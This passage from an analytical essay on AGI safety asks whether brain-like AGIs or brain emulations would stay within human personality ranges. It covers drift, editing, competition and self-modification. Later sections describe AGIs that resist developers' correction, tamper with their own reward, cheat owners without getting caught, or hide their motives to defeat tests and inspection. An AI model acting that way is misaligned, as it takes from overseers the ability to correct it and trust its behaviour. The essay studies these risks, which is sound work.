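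Circuits that behave alike under ordinary conditions may also behave differently under extreme ones. When Lamont Tang and colleagues warmed this circuit in crabs, it kept its rhythm up to about 23°C in all the animals. At higher temperatures, the rhythm broke down in different ways in different crabs. Two AGI designs that passed the same tests of kindness might likewise behave differently from each other once they had more power or speed than any person.

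These results come from very small circuits and may not carry over from three cells to a mind. The models' settings were also fixed, whereas real neurons adjust their own channels and people learn to allow for their weaknesses. A bold and slightly inattentive AGI might likewise become more careful after a few minor accidents. So an average design could work well, but its designers could not assume that it would just because every setting was ordinary.

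Copying all the settings of one real person would be safer, because that combination has worked at least once. The designers would not need to know about correlations or curved regions. But they would have to measure every setting in the same person, which nobody can do, and they would also copy that person's faults.

### A range that includes cruel people

The human range includes murderers and tyrants, so keeping every parameter inside it would not make an AGI good. A critic could reasonably ask what purpose the measurements serve.

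The best reason to keep design parameters inside measured human ranges is that it would make the AGI easier to predict. People have long experience of vain, jealous and cowardly characters. They know that vain people are easy to flatter and that cowards tend to hide their mistakes, so they can watch for these weaknesses and arrange work around them. If developers knew that an AGI would be close to a familiar type of person, they could use this experience, or decide not to build it. They would have no comparable experience to draw on if the AGI's mind were unlike any human's.

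Byrnes bases his hopes for human-like AGI on the best people rather than typical ones, noting in *My AGI safety research* that "at least a few humans turn out wise and kind". He adds that if people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably can too, and if people can't, we are doomed whatever we build.

But people usually achieve good things in groups whose members have different temperaments and correct each other's mistakes. A million copies of one AGI would lack that variety. Byrnes accepts that some people are helping with the problem of AI while others are making it worse, so he wants to know what makes them different.

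Designers could base the limits only on people known for their wisdom and kindness, if they could agree on who those were. But they would then have too little data. If one person in 1,000 qualified, the white matter charts would include about 35 of them. Researchers cannot calculate D² for 50 traits from 35 people, because the method requires more people than traits.

It is also unclear whether designers should always stay inside the human range. Byrnes would like his truth-seeking AGI to be "vaguely in the human distribution of temperament", though far towards the nerdy end. But he also hopes researchers could give it a stronger commitment to the truth than any person has, making it unusually good at seeing through misleading stories.

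The same question arises at the low end of the range for spite. If everyone is capable of at least a little spite, a strict rule would require the designers to include some, even though an AGI without any would not be very different from people they know.

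## What would keep a design in range after it is built

The surest way to start a mind inside the joint range would be to copy a whole person. Whole brain emulation, a proposed technique, would do this by running a particular person's brain as a computer program, so nobody would need to measure each trait. But the copy would live in conditions that no person has lived in, and its owners could alter it. Either could move it out of range, and the same is true of a brain-like AGI that started in range.

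### How to copy a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. Both produce the same outputs as a brain, but an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would be only a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

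Building an emulation takes three steps:

1. While the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons, and switch some of them on or off to see how the others respond.
2. After its death, they preserve the brain, typically cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice. Software traces the neurons and their connections, and people correct its mistakes.
3. They write equations for how the neurons behave, fit them to the recordings, and run the resulting network in a real or simulated body.

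The second step has gone furthest. In 2024 a consortium finished mapping the brain of an adult female fruit fly, which has 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's whole brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far. Maps of larger brains are much further off. Researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024, but they had fully corrected only 104 of its neurons by the 2025 report.

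Recording neurons is even harder. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best results cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*.

The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes mapping every connection in a human brain as "far beyond technical and economic feasibility" at present. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, guesses that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. He says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Stanford announced a more immediate project in November 2026, a "digital twin" of the human brain trained on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to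 build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

### The fly that was not uploaded

In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced that the start-up Eon Systems had already copied an insect. Eon had connected an existing model of the fly's brain to a simulated body, and a video showed the body walking, grooming and looking for food. But the brain model only chose between commands such as "turn left" and "groom", and controllers built into the body moved the legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a few simple rules, such as "if there is sugar, feed", would have produced much the same video.

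Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues connected a simulated fly's body to a network based on the wiring of a worm. They called the combination a "digital sphinx", and after they trained it with reinforcement learning, it walked too. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist quoted in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, thinks any random network connected this way might walk.

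Normal-looking behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a copy is faithful. An emulated person might chat pleasantly for an afternoon and still lack the original's patience or scruples. The non-profit Carboncopies responded to Eon's announcement by calling for agreed criteria for success (*The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*).

### Why a copy's personality might change

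In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes expects that even with a brain scan and a good theory of the brain, it would be hard to get an emulation running and harder still to avoid dangerous long-term changes to its personality. He does not explain why, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (djbinder, 2026) describes how such changes could arise.

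Most current brain models keep connection strengths fixed, so they can't form memories and might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. An emulation that ran for years would need rules for how connections change over hours and days. These rules depend on complicated chemistry inside each cell, and researchers can't watch the connections change throughout a living brain because the methods that show them in enough detail destroy the tissue.

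Small errors in these rules could have large effects. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, and lack of sleep disrupts memory, though neither alters the brain's large-scale wiring. djbinder therefore expects an emulation with slightly wrong rules to resemble someone who has taken drugs for years. It would be recognisably the same person, but its learning, emotions and personality would be different.

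A commenter on the fly essay was more hopeful, because artificial neural networks keep working after engineers remove connections or add noise. Another commenter replied that random errors tend to cancel out, but an error that affects every connection in the same way does not. If a neuron has 10,000 equally strong inputs and each is wrong by about 10% in a random direction, the total is typically wrong by 0.1%. If each input is 10% too strong, the total is also 10% too strong. A mistaken rule for how connections change would affect them all in the same way, so an emulation could leave the human range even if nobody tampered with it.

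### Brain-like AI might come first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that research on brain emulation might produce brain-like AI before it produced a faithful copy of anyone's brain. Engineers who understood how the cortex learns could build a learning machine without mapping any particular person's brain. The machine would have a Learning Subsystem without the human Steering Subsystem.

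*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* discusses this worry. It expects the research to do harm before an emulation is finished, though it accepts that a finished emulation would be mostly aligned with human values, as well as very powerful and cut off from humanity. A reply to the essay mostly agrees, but makes an exception for mapping the wiring of whole brains. The exception seems reasonable, since such maps could help researchers find the circuits behind social instincts as well as those behind learning. Byrnes would like people to develop brain-scanning technology before anyone builds a brain-like AGI, but doubts they will.

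### Selecting and editing copies

Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, calls emulation "not a stable resting point". One reason is that owners would copy some emulations far more than others. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of perhaps a thousand people or fewer, chosen for their productivity.

Choosing people for one trait also changes the average of any trait correlated with it, even if nobody selects for or against that second trait. If productivity follows a bell curve, the 1,000 most productive people out of eight billion would average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose productivity has a correlation of −0.2 with willingness to drop one's work and help someone. Those 1,000 people would then average about 1.1 standard deviations below the population average in willingness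 to help, and about 86% of them would be less willing to help than the average person.

Selection alone cannot take emulations outside the joint range, because each one is a copy of somebody who existed, but editing can. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how owners could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, or alter the software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. The owners would delete those copies and use the few that worked better as the template for the next generation.

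Anyone who judged the copies only by their output would keep any side effect that did not reduce it. For example, they would keep an edit that made a copy a better engineer but slightly less sympathetic. Small changes could also add up unnoticed. If each generation had 0.1 standard deviations less sympathy than the last, the total drop after 50 generations would be five standard deviations. To catch this, testers would have to compare each version with the original person, not just with its predecessor.

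Shulman's way to avoid fatigue is to keep replacing a working emulation with a fresh copy from a saved version. This could also prevent drift if the owners trusted the saved version's motives. The emulations would have to be willing to be deleted for the sake of a shared purpose. Shulman calls a group of such emulations a "superorganism". The same method would work for a brain-like AGI.

But resetting a mind removes what it has learned. Owners could save a new version after each useful lesson, but that would also save any change in its motives. Whether stable motives do good also depends on who chooses them. Shulman points out that a government could staff its army and police with identical loyal copies, and use them either to protect a democratic constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent.

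### Competition

Owners who preferred kind, well-rested AGIs might not be able to afford them if their rivals used selfish or tireless ones. Shulman expects that in an unregulated market, people would keep making emulations until their wages barely covered the cost of running them. A line of copies that was even modestly more productive could then outbid the others for computers. Competitors might have to adopt edits that raised productivity even if those edits also raised the risk of insanity or changed values.

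If one copy in a million had such an edit, and its line grew 5% faster each week than the rest, that line would outnumber the rest after about five and a half years. If it grew 50% faster, this would take eight months.

Byrnes expects similar pressure to replace generous AGIs with selfish ones. Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, argues that where competition is everywhere, a thinking being most needs a consistent reward mechanism directed at its own survival. Selfish AGIs could become common even if no developer wanted them, because they would devote fewer resources to others.

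Competition can also favour decent AGIs, because a selfish one might cheat its owner, and customers might pay more for one they could trust. But customers can reward only honesty they can check, so an AGI that cheated without getting caught would keep its advantage.

For emulations, cost might matter more than any of this. djbinder estimates that each one would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. It would cost about $40,000 an hour and run at no more than about five times human speed. An hour's worth of human work would therefore cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. At those prices, companies would replace emulations with cheaper AI systems instead of making vast numbers of copies of hard-working people. Those systems need not resemble any human.

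### Drift through learning

Continual learning could change a brain-like AGI's motives even if nobody edited it and it faced no competition. Byrnes's theory suggests that the reward function would limit this, since desires tend to fade when they stop predicting reward. The AGI might pick up odd interests, but its drives would keep pulling it back towards whatever they rewarded. That helps only if the drives reward the right things in its new circumstances.

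How far a mind drifts depends on whether its changes have a consistent direction. If a trait moves 0.1 standard deviations in a random direction every year, after t years it has typically moved 0.1√t, which is 0.9 after 80 years and 3.2 after 1,000. If it instead moves 0.01 every year in the same direction, it has moved 0.8 after 80 years and 10 after 1,000. The two kinds of drift look similar over a human lifetime, but an AGI that thought 1,000 times as fast as a person would go through 1,000 years of drift in one calendar year.

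Keeping an AGI away from the world would not necessarily stop it from changing. Byrnes thinks careful philosophical reflection alone could transform its concepts. A person who cares about "souls" and then stops believing in them has to decide what to care about instead, and an AGI might face many such decisions.

### Changing itself

An AGI could also rewrite its own code or build a successor. The main obstacle to a change in its motives is that it would judge the change by the motives it already had. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children, even if they knew they would be happier afterwards. An AGI that cared about people would have the same reason to refuse an edit that stopped it caring. Byrnes relies partly on this. He doesn't want to fix an AGI's values permanently, but hopes it would use foresight to preserve the ones that mattered to it. He thinks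 his plans would survive self-modification if they worked at all, though he admits he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

This could protect an AGI's motives, but it would not keep the AGI in the human range. An AGI that wanted to help people might remove its tiredness and forgetfulness because they got in the way. It might add neurons for the same reason. Each change would serve its present motives but give it a combination of traits that no human has, with side effects it might fail to predict. djbinder notes that minor changes in brain chemistry can already alter personality, and that making someone much cleverer would be a far larger change.

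A desire to keep one's motives preserves bad motives as well as good ones. An AGI that had learned to want the wrong things would have a reason to stop its developers from correcting it.

It also matters whether the AGI wants good things to happen or wants reward. Koene expects some thinking beings to learn to modify their own reward mechanisms to get more reward over time. An AGI that wanted people to be happy would have no reason to make its reward function reward it when they were miserable, but an AGI that wanted the reward itself would. The two could behave identically until they gained access to their own code.

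### Tests and inspection

Developers could test a digital mind far more thoroughly than an employer can test a job applicant. Shulman suggests putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observing the software directly. Developers could restart the same saved mind 10,000 times and give it the same chance to steal each time, and it would not remember the earlier trials.

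If an AGI passed all 10,000 tests, its developers could be 95% confident that it would steal in fewer than about 3 of every 10,000 such temptations. (In general, n tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.) But if a million copies each met 100 such temptations a day, a rate at that limit could mean 30,000 thefts a day. The calculation assumes that real temptations are like the staged ones.

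This assumption is the main reason to agree with Byrnes that tests and inspection would not be enough. In a test, developers can't stage real power or inventions that nobody has thought of yet. The AGI would also keep learning after it passed the tests, so the labels developers had attached to its concepts could become outdated.

Checking works better if developers repeat it throughout the AGI's life. They could save the original version, compare later ones with it every week, and stop the system if it had moved too far. This would work well against gradual drift and careless editing. Inspection could also show things that tests can't, such as whether an AGI returned a lost wallet out of concern for its owner or because it suspected a test. If tests and inspection each independently missed one problem in ten, together they would miss one in 100. An AGI trying to hide its motives would probably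 learn to defeat both, so the real figure could be much worse.

djbinder doubts that an emulation would be more trustworthy than other AI, partly because people can see more clearly into the internal states of language models and will have put far more effort into testing them. A brain-like AGI might fall somewhere in between. Its programmers would know its reward function exactly, but would have to discover what it had learned.

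### Limits that developers agree on

Developers could resist competitive pressure by agreeing not to build AGIs with certain traits, or not to edit them beyond certain limits. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce. In the scenario Byrnes plans for, brain-like AGI needs far less computing power than most people expect, and many other groups can build one within a year or two of the first, perhaps within months. Most researchers he counts as working towards it are also committed to publishing their ideas and code. Governments would struggle to find every training run, let alone check what each system found rewarding. To enforce a limit on spite, an inspector would have to read the reward function and confirm that the running system used it, which is harder than counting chips.

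Shulman proposes that rival countries could use emulations as inspectors. Each side would contribute copies to a joint team, which could examine both countries' systems and report any violation of the agreement. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and their memories would regularly be reset to an earlier saved state, so they couldn't pass secrets to their own side. This would work only if each side already had minds whose motives it could trust, which is much of what the agreement is meant to secure.

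No law or laboratory safety framework in force in 2026 appears to mention combinations of traits that no human has, or to require an AI's drives to stay within human ranges. Laboratory frameworks mainly set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer, because it lists seeking power and harmfully resisting changes to goals among the tendencies that developers of the most advanced models should consider. An AGI that guarded its good motives against drift might resist changes in this way, and developers would have to work out whether it was protecting its compassion or a mistake they had made.
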